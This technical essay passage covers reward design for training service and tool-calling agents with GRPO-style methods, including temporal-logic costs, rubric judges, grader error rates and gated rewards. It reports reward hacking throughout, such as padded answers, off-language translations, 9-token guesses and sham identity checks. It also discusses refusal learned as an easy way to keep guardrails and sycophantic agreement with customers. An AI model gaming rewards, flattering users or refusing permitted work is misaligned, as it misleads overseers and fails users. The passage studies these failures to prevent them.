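A rule such as "verify identity before changing the account" depends on the order of events, so a check on a single message can't test it. *Linear temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the identity rule becomes

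(¬change U verified) ∨ G ¬change.

The first half forbids any change until the customer is verified. On its own it would be too strict, because "until" also requires verification at some point, and a customer who only asks about opening hours needn't prove who they are. The second half allows conversations with no change at all. Xiao and colleagues use a formula of the same form to require a policy check before any refund.

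Software can convert the formula into a small machine that reads the log one step at a time. Here it needs to remember only whether verification has succeeded. A cost of 1 for each change made while the customer is unverified gives:

| Step | Agent's action | Status before the action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the delivery policy | Unverified | 0 |
| 2 | Changes the delivery address | Unverified | 1 |
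| 3 | Looks up the customer's email and finds a match | Unverified | 0 |
| 4 | Files the return | Verified | 0 |

Penalizing each unverified change avoids two problems. Strictly speaking, the formula is false from step 2 onwards, and no later action can make it true. A machine that penalized every step on which the formula was false would give this conversation a total penalty of 3, and the agent could reduce it by ending the call early. A machine that penalized only the first breach would add no penalty for a second unverified change.

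The rule should also define "verified" to mean that the lookup returned a match. If it means only that the agent called the lookup tool, the agent can satisfy the rule with any email address.

Other rules can't produce a cost as promptly. If the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, G(refund → F confirmation), the machine can't record a breach until the conversation ends, because the agent could still send the confirmation before then. An agent that does nothing incurs no cost under the identity rule, so the cost must be combined with a reward for finishing the task.

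In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with costs of this kind in a simple navigation world and a driving simulator. In the driving simulator, the collision rate fell from 0.262 with ordinary PPO to 0.143 with their strictest version. But they ran each method only three times, and the standard deviations were about 0.11, so the difference could be partly luck. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed slightly more of the route on average than the best temporal version, although its results varied enormously between runs. In the navigation world, the temporal versions hit walls about as often as ordinary PPO did.

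How to convert a rule into a cost is therefore well defined, but there is little evidence that training on that cost improves behaviour, and what there is comes from domains other than language. Xiao and colleagues leave using their contracts as training rewards to future work.

### One judgement or many

Much of a procedure can't be checked with code. For example, assessing whether the agent explained a refusal properly takes a judge model and a set of written criteria, called a *rubric*. The judge can read the whole rubric and return one score, or it can give a verdict on each criterion, and the verdicts are then added up. Several recent experiments compare these designs, mostly on answers to health questions.

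Giving the judge a rubric clearly helps. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. When the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. When the judge had a rubric for each question, the model scored 35.9%. Rubrics also made judges agree better with human preferences, especially small judges, which matters when a training run needs many thousands of verdicts. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic ones. With these question-specific rubrics, having the judge give one overall score worked better than taking a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

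*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates that last comparison by keeping the wording of every criterion the same and changing only the scoring. It measures coverage, the score on criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
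|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Verdicts in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the summed reward, a reminder to drink water could earn as much as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and it was far easier to produce. The model learned to write answers four times as long, often burying the important advice. Both alternatives reduced the damage, but neither restored appropriateness to its starting level. The choice mattered less in science, where neither alternative recovered more than 3.2 points. Science criteria tend to require a real derivation, so a model can't satisfy them by mentioning a topic.

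*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) got better results with separate criteria by introducing them one at a time during training. The judge compared pairs of answers on each criterion in use. The newest criterion carried half the weight and the older ones shared the rest. On HealthBench, this improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a single score based on a whole rubric. The gain was still 13.4% when the judge scored answers individually.

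On short stories, by contrast, adding criteria gradually without comparisons did no better than the single score, while comparisons without the gradual schedule achieved most of the improvement. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably score a single answer on a definite criterion, such as whether it lists the side effects, but needs a second answer for comparison when the criterion is a matter of taste. Their HealthBench experiment changed both the schedule and the separation of criteria, so it can't show how much the separation contributed.

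Separate verdicts on the steps of an operating procedure are useful even if the reward eventually uses a broader score, because they show which steps the agent misses. They also let a team analyse the judge's errors criterion by criterion, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. But adding the verdicts up as if they were independent is risky. An agent that never looked up the order, for example, deserves no credit for a neat list of return details. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this problem. It also helps to mark the criteria that nothing else may offset, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does by separating essential criteria from additional ones. For tone, which is closer to the short stories, comparing two replies is likely to work better than scoring each alone.

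### A production service agent

*How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (Ant International, 2026) describes a rubric in commercial use. The company's agent answers merchants' questions about payments, refunds and settlements. To build it, the company replaced a chain of separate modules with one model, which it trained in three stages.

The first stage continued the model's pre-training on manuals, internal guides and question-and-answer pairs to teach it the business. The second was supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples, including service dialogues and questions built from operating procedures. Prices, exchange rates and other facts that change quickly stayed outside the model, because early versions memorised them and were hard to correct. The third stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, in conversations with a simulated merchant drawn from 3,000 profiles.

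The reward model for this last stage scores whole conversations on 20 dimensions, according to the main text. The published list for human annotators has 17 pass-or-fail items:

- Six cover compliance, such as verifying identity before revealing account details, masking phone numbers, and not promising a call the agent can't make.
- Eight cover the solution, including factual accuracy, following the operating procedure, and not asking for the same information twice.
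- Three cover manner: correcting misunderstandings politely, sounding courteous, and writing fluently.

Each item has its own definition and a rule for scoring 0 or 1, which reduces disagreement between annotators. The reward is a weighted average of the dimensions. Reinforcement learning raised it from 81.41 to 95.05 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.11 to 96.13 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Ant International used the same measure for training and testing, so these gains mostly show that the models learned to score well on the reward model. A serious fault can also have little effect on an average. If all 17 items had equal weight, an agent that did everything else perfectly but always revealed account details without checking identity would score 94.

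In an online comparison with the older system, the share of enquiries resolved without human staff rose from 64.3% to 83.3%, and the response time fell from 18.7 to 8 seconds. These results suggest that the product is useful, but the new system differed in almost every respect, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. An agent that is slow to hand over to staff also scores better on resolution rate, even when the procedure requires a handover.

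Ant International found its human labels so inconsistent that a reward model trained on them made the agent worse. Cleaning the labels helped more than using a larger reward model. The simulated merchants sounded human to experts but behaved differently from real ones. About 10% of real users asked for a human agent, compared with 1.7% of simulated ones. Training also pushed the agent towards pleasing customers, including agreeing with their mistakes. The company concluded that compliance violations must act as a veto, which a weighted average alone does not provide.

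### Checking a grader before training

A team can test a grader like any other detector. People label a sample of conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean conversations that the grader flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of breaches that it fails to flag.

Low error rates can be misleading when breaches are rare. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of conversations, and a grader has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. In 10,000 conversations, it would produce:

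| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Rule kept | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Of the 288 flagged conversations, 198 (69%) are innocent. Even a grader that missed nothing would flag 100 guilty conversations and 198 innocent ones. For at least half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate here must be about 0.9% or lower.

GRPO can turn each of these mistakes into a large update. With these rates, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one false alarm and an 8% chance of containing a real breach. If all eight would otherwise earn the same reward, a single flagged rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 whether or not it broke the rule. Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but if the judge consistently flags replies that mention the Mastercard only to explain why it can't receive the refund, the agent will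 learn to stop giving that explanation.

A second check on flagged conversations can reduce false flags and takes little extra grading. If it clears nine in ten of the wrongly flagged conversations and keeps all the correctly flagged ones, about 20 false flags remain alongside 90 correct ones. The second grader should work differently from the first, because graders built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

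The miss rate is also hard to measure because breaches are rare. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about five breaches. A more practical approach is to collect known breaches from complaints and earlier failures, and to create others by editing clean transcripts, for instance by deleting the identity check. Gunjal and colleagues similarly tested their judges on pairs of medical answers, one approved and one deliberately altered. Artificial breaches may be easier to spot than real ones, so the sample should include both.

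The sample has to be large enough to support a decision. Six false alarms in 300 clean conversations suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If a grader catches all of 60 known breaches, its miss rate could still be close to 5%.

Xiao and colleagues replayed their contracts over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, and for 19 of the models they flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones. The false-alarm rate varied by model, reaching 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a team should test a grader on conversations from the model it plans to train. Correcting the most influential input to the checks raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all the misses came from breaches that no contract covered, so adding rules would help more than making the existing ones more precise.

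The figures also go out of date as the model changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that a different judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half after training with summed verdicts. The model had learned, in part, how to satisfy that kind of judge, so the hand-labelling has to continue during training, with fresh conversations each time.

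## Adding signals with weights

Once the graders are accurate enough, the simplest way to combine their scores is to multiply each by a weight and add the results:

reward = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …

As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out, the weights in a sum determine how much gain on one check makes up for a loss on another. If filing a return has a weight of 1 and following the refund rule has a weight of 3, breaking the rule once raises the total reward if it leads to four more filed returns, but lowers it if it leads to only two. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) combined separately predicted scores for safety and other aspects to train models with GRPO, an early use of that method outside reasoning tasks.

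Under GRPO, weights chosen in this way often don't control training as the team expects, because normalisation can cancel a weight and because some signals are much easier to earn than others.

### How GRPO loses a weight

GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a group of two rollouts, each of which can earn 0 or 1 on two signals. Their totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases, the worse rollout gets an advantage of −0.71 and the better one gets +0.71. If the totals differ by d, each is d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is d/√2. Dividing the distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives 1/√2, or 0.71, whatever the value of d.

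The effect of the weights disappears in the same way. Suppose the refund rule has a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 0.1. If two rollouts keep the rule but only one is courteous, their totals are 1 and 1.1, and their advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. If both are courteous but only one keeps the rule, their totals are 0.1 and 1.1, and the advantages are the same as before. In these pairs, breaking the refund rule affects the advantages no more than being discourteous does, although its weight is ten times as large.

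In larger groups, this happens whenever only one signal varies. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, point out that hard prompts often produce such groups. If no rollout completes the main task, only a secondary signal differs between rollouts, and it produces full-sized advantages however small its weight.

When several signals vary at once, the one with the widest spread has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated signals in very large groups, each signal's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such signals have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. A reward model whose scores vary by several points can therefore have more influence than a yes-or-no rule check with the same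 weight.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate from English, rewarding them with one score for accuracy and another for readability. For translation into Japanese, training with GRPO raised the readability score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, in some cases by answering in English. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training.

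### Normalising each signal first

*MO-GRPO* addresses this by normalising each signal within the group and then adding the results with equal weights, which reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. Ordinary GRPO did even better, at 1.2%, once Ichihara and colleagues repaired the faulty grader by giving outputs in the wrong language a very bad readability score.

GDPO, from researchers at NVIDIA, starts with the same step and adds weights and a second normalisation:

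1. For each signal, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts.

The last step stops the advantages from growing as a team adds signals. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it. For groups of two rollouts and equal weights, the two methods compare as follows, with GDPO's figures taken before the batch step:

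| Difference between the two rollouts | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout earns one signal, the other earns nothing | 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| One rollout earns both signals, the other earns nothing | 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |
| One rollout earns both signals, the other earns one | 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| Each rollout earns a different signal | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in advantage between a rollout and a total failure is now twice as large when the rollout succeeds on both signals as when it succeeds on one. Weights also keep their relative effect. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a difference in the refund rule gives ±0.71, and a difference in courtesy gives ±0.07. The batch step divides both by the same number, so the ratio stays at ten to one. However, if almost every group in a batch differs only in courtesy, the batch's standard deviation is also tiny, and dividing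 by it restores the courtesy advantages to full size.

GDPO doesn't break every tie. In the last row of the table, the two normalised signals are opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one signal and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They state that GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages, but this is true only if the weights are unequal.

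GDPO doesn't solve the returns desk's problem either. In the earlier group of four rollouts, two promised the Mastercard refund and filed nothing (A), one filed the return and sent the forbidden refund (B), and one refused and ended the conversation (C). GRPO gave B an advantage of +0.87. Under GDPO, B gets +1.5 for being the only rollout to file the return and only −0.5 for breaking a rule that three of the four broke. With equal weights, the sum is +1.0, so training still makes the forbidden refund more likely. The sum becomes negative only when the rule's weight is more than three times the weight for filing, and the same threshold applies under GRPO.

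### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 questions with known correct calls, using four rollouts per question. A format score of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness score from −3 to 3 compared the tool names and arguments with the right ones. The results are averages over five runs, measured on a public test of function calling:

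| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did modestly better than GRPO on both measures at both model sizes. Part of the gain may come from rescaling alone, since the correctness score has six times the range of the format score, and normalising them separately puts them on a common scale. Multi-turn tasks, which are closest to a service conversation, remained almost unsolved. The 3B model's accuracy on them was 3.14% with GRPO and 4.59% with GDPO.

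A simpler change is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so totals of 0 and 2 give larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1. On the 1.5B model, this left accuracy at 29.26%, but none of the outputs had the correct format.

The second set of experiments used mathematics problems and gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the AIME, a difficult American competition, a 1.5B model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore left accuracy nearly unchanged while reducing the share of over-long answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. With larger models the differences were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests.

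In coding, Liu and colleagues used three signals: the share of tests passed, length, and whether the program ran without errors. On one set of competition problems, GDPO and GRPO both passed 65.6% of tests, but fewer of GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed (2.5% against 3.9%), and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit (15.8% against 19.3%). On another set, GDPO's pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1% when the third signal was added.

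Results from other groups are mixed. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained image-captioning models with judge-based scores for correctness, completeness and style, and found GDPO better than GRPO. But *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from GDPO when training Qwen3-8B. GDPO scored 50.9% in mathematics, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, and 86.85% in a tool-use test, compared with 87.70%, although it made fewer tool calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log, lists four variants of GDPO that failed to beat a simpler baseline, but it is weak evidence against the method itself because one variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable.

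GDPO is easy to try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as a single setting in TRL, a widely used training library. The guide describes it as essential when signals have very different scales or variances, which fits these results better than a claim that GDPO always works better.

None of these tests trained an agent to follow a full operating procedure. The closest use of GDPO is in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a simulated caregiver and includes GDPO as a baseline, with safety as one of five signals. The paper criticises this setup for treating safety the same as every other signal.

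### When one signal is easier than another

Preserving a reward's weight doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will reflect the intended priority. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for a 7B model in mathematics while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The model clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

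Writing less is much easier than solving competition problems. In a run with a smaller model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Modestly reducing the weight on the length reward makes it less valuable, but the model can still earn almost all of it.

Liu and colleagues therefore made the length reward conditional, so that an answer earned its point for length only if it was also correct. For the 7B model, the AIME results were:

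| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditional reward was the only combination to beat the untrained model's accuracy. On AIME, it scored 4.6 percentage points higher than ordinary GDPO, but the set has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems. On the other four tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The conditional reward more clearly improved control over answer length. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, which it had not done before.

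Li and colleagues tested a stronger incentive to take shortcuts by giving a point to any answer under 200 tokens. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a held-out problem in at least one of four tries.

| Reward during training | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
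| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Separate normalisation, as in *MO-GRPO* | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Nine tokens are only enough to state a guess. Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with two yes-or-no signals, that training with equal weights always ends in the easier behaviour, even if the model starts out favouring the harder one. A small weight does not reliably prevent this. In a separate test, they rewarded negative final answers to imitate a faulty grader. A weight of 0.1 on this signal did little harm to the 4B model, but the 1.7B model came to answer almost every question with a negative number. Li and colleagues tested separate normalisation (GDPO) only with equal weights, so it is unknown whether combining it with a small weight would have kept the brevity reward from dominating.

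Their conditional reward gives 0 if the main signal fails, 0.5 if only the main signal succeeds, and 1 if both do. To choose the main signal, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each signal alone and picking the one that moves the model least from its starting point, because cheating tends to produce text that the original model would hardly ever write. In their tests on the Qwen models, training on the secondary signals moved the model at least 2.8 times as far as training on correctness did. A company usually knows its priorities already, but these short runs would also show which of its graders are easy to exploit.

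### Putting the rule first at the returns desk

A conditional reward solves one of the returns desk's problems. If filing counts only when the agent keeps the refund rule, B earns 0 on both signals. No rollout can score lower on either, so B's advantage can never be positive, whatever else is in the group. A large weight on the rule does not guarantee this, because the weight needed depends on the group. It had to be more than three times the weight on filing in the group of four, and would have to be more than seven times in a group of eight with six rollouts like A, one like B and one like C.

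Yuan and colleagues point out that a conditional reward discards useful distinctions among rollouts that fail the condition. For example, if courtesy also counts only when the agent follows the rule, training can no longer favour a polite rollout over a rude one when both break the rule. Early in training, when most rollouts fail, this removes much of the information in the secondary signals.

Their alternative is Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO). It normalises the main and secondary signals separately and adds them when they agree in sign. When they disagree, it shrinks the main advantage instead:

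combined advantage = main advantage × (1 − tanh(weight × |secondary advantage| ÷ |main advantage|)).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the secondary signal can reduce the main advantage almost to zero but can't reverse it. With Qwen3-8B, PAPO scored 59.9% on mathematics, about nine points more than GRPO and GDPO, and 89.93% on the tool-use test.

PAPO has a final normalisation within the group, though, which preserves the order of the rollouts but not their signs. For the group with two rollouts like A, one like B and one like C, the methods give these advantages:

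| Method | Each A: promises the refund, files nothing | B: files the return, sends the forbidden refund | C: refuses and ends the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | −0.87 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| GDPO, equal weights | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| GDPO, rule weighted 4 to 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
| PAPO, rule as the main signal | −0.78 | +0.25 | +1.31 |
| GDPO, filing counts only if the agent keeps the rule | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

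The GDPO rows omit the batch step, so only their signs and proportions can be compared with those of the other rows. PAPO correctly ranks B below C but still reinforces the forbidden refund, because two rollouts were even worse.

In the last row, the highest-scoring rollout is C, which refused to help, and refusing is an easy way to keep almost any guardrail. A rollout that filed the return properly would have earned more than C, but a model that seldom manages this will learn to refuse first. If the condition were reversed, so that the rule counted only when the agent filed the return, a rollout that issued the forbidden refund would instead earn credit for filing. A shop that will accept neither refusals nor forbidden refunds has to require both filing the return and following the rule, for example by multiplying the signals.

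### What separate normalisation costs

The method of Ichihara and colleagues is unaffected by the scale of each signal. They present this as a benefit, but it is also a drawback for penalties. If one rollout in a group breaks a rule and the others don't, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantage whether the grader deducts 1 point or 100.

The hotel negotiator's judge, for instance, deducted 5 points for a clumsy phrase and 30 for taking silence as consent. Under GDPO, these amounts would affect the ranking when both faults occurred in the same group. But a group whose only fault was a clumsy phrase would receive the same advantages as a group whose only fault was taking silence as consent. To preserve the difference, a team has to make each level of severity a separate signal and weight it by importance.

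GDPO normalises each signal separately, so a rule adds nothing to the update when all the rollouts in a group break it or all follow it, whatever its weight. If the model always breaks the rule, the team first has to get some compliant rollouts another way, such as by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations.

When only some rollouts break the rule, the penalty for each breach depends on how common breaches are. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no scores. Each rollout that breaks the rule gets −√(number that keep it ÷ number that break it). In a group of eight:

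| Rollouts that break the rule | Advantage of each | Sum over all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 2 | −1.73 | −3.46 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | −2.65 |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by eight; dividing by seven, as in the earlier examples, makes them about 6% smaller. Either way, the penalty for a single breach is smallest when the model breaks the rule most often and becomes severe when breaches are rare. A severe penalty helps remove the last breaches but also magnifies the effect of the grader's false alarms. The training signal therefore does not penalize each forbidden refund by a fixed amount, even if the business treats each one as a fixed cost.

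Normalisation can also exaggerate small differences between continuous scores. If a judge rates the tone of four replies at 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.82, their normalised scores are −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22. GRPO gave the same advantages to the first four refund rollouts, which ranged from complete failure to complete success. The 0.02 difference in ratings may be only noise in the judge. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, suspect that this effect made GDPO waste effort on a length score that varied only between 0.61 and 0.76 among otherwise acceptable answers.

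One way to avoid such exaggeration is to measure each signal's mean and standard deviation on a sample of conversations before training and keep them fixed. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this in translation, it also prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability, and did only slightly worse than normalising within each group. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than group normalisation. However, the means and standard deviations differed between kinds of text, so a shop that handles both refunds and technical faults might need separate values for each.

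### Signals that overlap

Weights can also mislead when graders partly measure the same thing. Three graders included the hotel negotiator's ban on internal terms, so the agent could lose points three times for leaking a single term. The weight on any one of those graders would understate how much the ban counted in total.

Olaleye and colleagues work out how large this effect is. They divide the normalised signals into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original signals, and calculate the weights that a plain weighted sum really applies to the components. In matrix form, the effective weights are Σ^½w, where w holds the chosen weights and Σ the correlations between signals. For two signals with correlation ρ, define

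p = (√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)) ÷ 2 and q = (√(1 + ρ) − √(1 − ρ)) ÷ 2.

The effective weights are then pa + qb and qa + pb, where a and b are the chosen weights. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, then p is 0.89 and q is 0.45. The effective weights are 1.12 and 0.89, so the ratio between them is 1.25 to 1 instead of the chosen 2 to 1.

Whether the overlap between scores needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If a shop values each score for its own sake, the overlap needs no correction. If the weight on brevity is supposed to reward brevity beyond what accuracy already brings, the overlap distorts that weight. Olaleye and colleagues' method, WAS-PO, assumes the second meaning and removes the correlation before adding the signals.

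The correction can turn a reward into a penalty. After it, the lighter signal's weight is proportional to pb − qa, which is negative when q/p is greater than b/a. Because p² + q² = 1 and 2pq = ρ, this happens exactly when

ρ > 2ab ÷ (a² + b²).

The threshold is 0.8 with weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 with weights of 1 and 0.3. Beyond the threshold, the model gets a higher combined reward by doing worse on the signal with the smaller weight.

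Olaleye and colleagues observed this in school mathematics, with a weight of 1 on correct answers and 0.3 on following a set format. The format reward was conditional on a correct answer, so the two signals had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Under WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. Conditional rewards create such correlations by design, so teams that use them should be wary of WAS-PO's correction.

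In tool calling with a 1.5B model, WAS-PO raised the weighted training reward by 3.8% over GDPO with three signals and by 3.9% with four. It was ahead in all ten pairs of runs. On held-out questions, the advantage disappeared:

| Held-out accuracy score | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three signals | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four signals (two runs) | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

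With two and four signals, plain GRPO did as well as either alternative, although its three-signal runs varied widely. WAS-PO also normalises over the batch instead of the group, so these results don't isolate the effect of its correction for overlap. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy. Their advice to merge signals that measure nearly the same thing is more useful. The hotel negotiator would then have one score, with one weight, for leaked internal terms.

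### Basing weights on reliability

Most teams choose weights by hand, and some methods adjust them during training. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates them before training starts, using ratings from a language model. The model rated about 70,000 pairs of replies on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. For each rule, the researchers measured the entropy of the ratings, which is low when most ratings are the same and high when they are spread evenly over the scale. Ratings for high-entropy rules were less accurate at identifying the reply that people preferred. On one dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96.

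ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−entropy ÷ 2). A reward model with these weights ranked 88.5% of pairs of replies correctly on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. The test measured only how well the reward model ranked replies, and no agent was trained with that reward model.

Entropy also depends on how often a fault occurs, which is separate from how reliable its grader is. A yes-or-no check that fails 1% of replies has an entropy of 0.06, and one that fails half has an entropy of 0.69. ENCORE would give the first about 1.4 times the weight of the second, even if the first checked for missing commas and the second for forbidden refunds. The calculation may help a team give less weight to a vague rubric, but the business still has to decide how much each fault matters.

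## Gates, products and large penalties

If a shop never wants to accept a forbidden refund in exchange for a filed return, its training reward must rank the refund rule above success. The team can subtract a penalty larger than all the other rewards combined, or multiply the scores so that a zero on one cancels the rest. Such a product is a *gate*, a rule that cancels some or all of the reward unless a condition is met. The team can also keep the scores separate and compare attempts on the refund rule first, using filing only to break ties.

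The table shows each method applied to the four refund rollouts. Filing the return adds one point, and in the penalty column, breaking the rule subtracts three.

| Rollout | Large penalty | Product | Place in a strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: promises the forbidden refund, files nothing | −3 | 0 | Fourth |
| B: files the return, sends the forbidden refund | −2 | 0 | Third |
| C: refuses and ends the conversation | 0 | 0 | Second |
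| D: explains the rule, files the return properly | 1 | 1 | First |

All three methods rank D first. But the product gives a refusal the same score as a forbidden refund. In a group without a rollout like D, the product is 0 for every rollout, so the model learns nothing from that group.

### An assistant for investment advisers

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, used both a large penalty and a product to train an assistant for investment advisers. The assistant, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, answers questions by calling tools that look up client portfolios, fund profiles, market data and compliance records. It must not guarantee a return or recommend an individual stock.

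Training had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 4,200 demonstrations. Language models wrote about 60% of these, advisers and compliance officers wrote about 25%, and the rest came from logs of the previous system. The second stage was GRPO on more than 10,000 queries, with eight rollouts per query in a sandbox that copied the company's data. The third was DPO on pairs of replies that compliance officers had compared.

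The reward in the GRPO stage was the sum of four parts:

| Part | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 or 1 | Whether the output parses and has the right fields, a reasoning trace and correctly spelled tool names |
| Correctness | 0 to 1 | No invented tool name (0 or 1) × share of the required tools called × accuracy of the parameters |
| Efficiency | 0 to 1 | 1 for the fewest steps needed, less for each extra step |
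| Compliance | −10 or 0 | −10 if text patterns or a small trained classifier detect a violation |

Liu describes the format score as a gate that keeps any malformed attempt from being reinforced, but the formula adds it to the other scores. An attempt that leaves out its reasoning trace and otherwise does everything right would score 2. A well-formed attempt with 0.4 for correctness and 0.5 for efficiency would score 1.9, so GRPO would favour the malformed one.

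*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, has a real gate. It gives an attempt that runs out of tokens a fixed score of −0.5 and applies the rubric only to complete attempts. The fixed score must still be lower than any score a complete attempt can get, or an unfinished attempt could rank above a complete one. This could happen in *RUBAS* because it deducts 0.6 from a complete attempt with no reasoning in its final response. With a rubric score of 0, that attempt would get −0.6.

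### What multiplying changed

Liu tested the agent on 500 real queries from the advisers:

| Version | Tool errors | Tasks completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system of separate modules | 38% | 62% | 12.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 68% | 10.5% |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 21% | 82% | 6.5% |
| GRPO, correctness scores added | 22% | 80% | 6.2% |
| GRPO, correctness scores multiplied | 15% | 88% | Not reported |
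| The same, followed by DPO | 14% | 91% | 0.8% |

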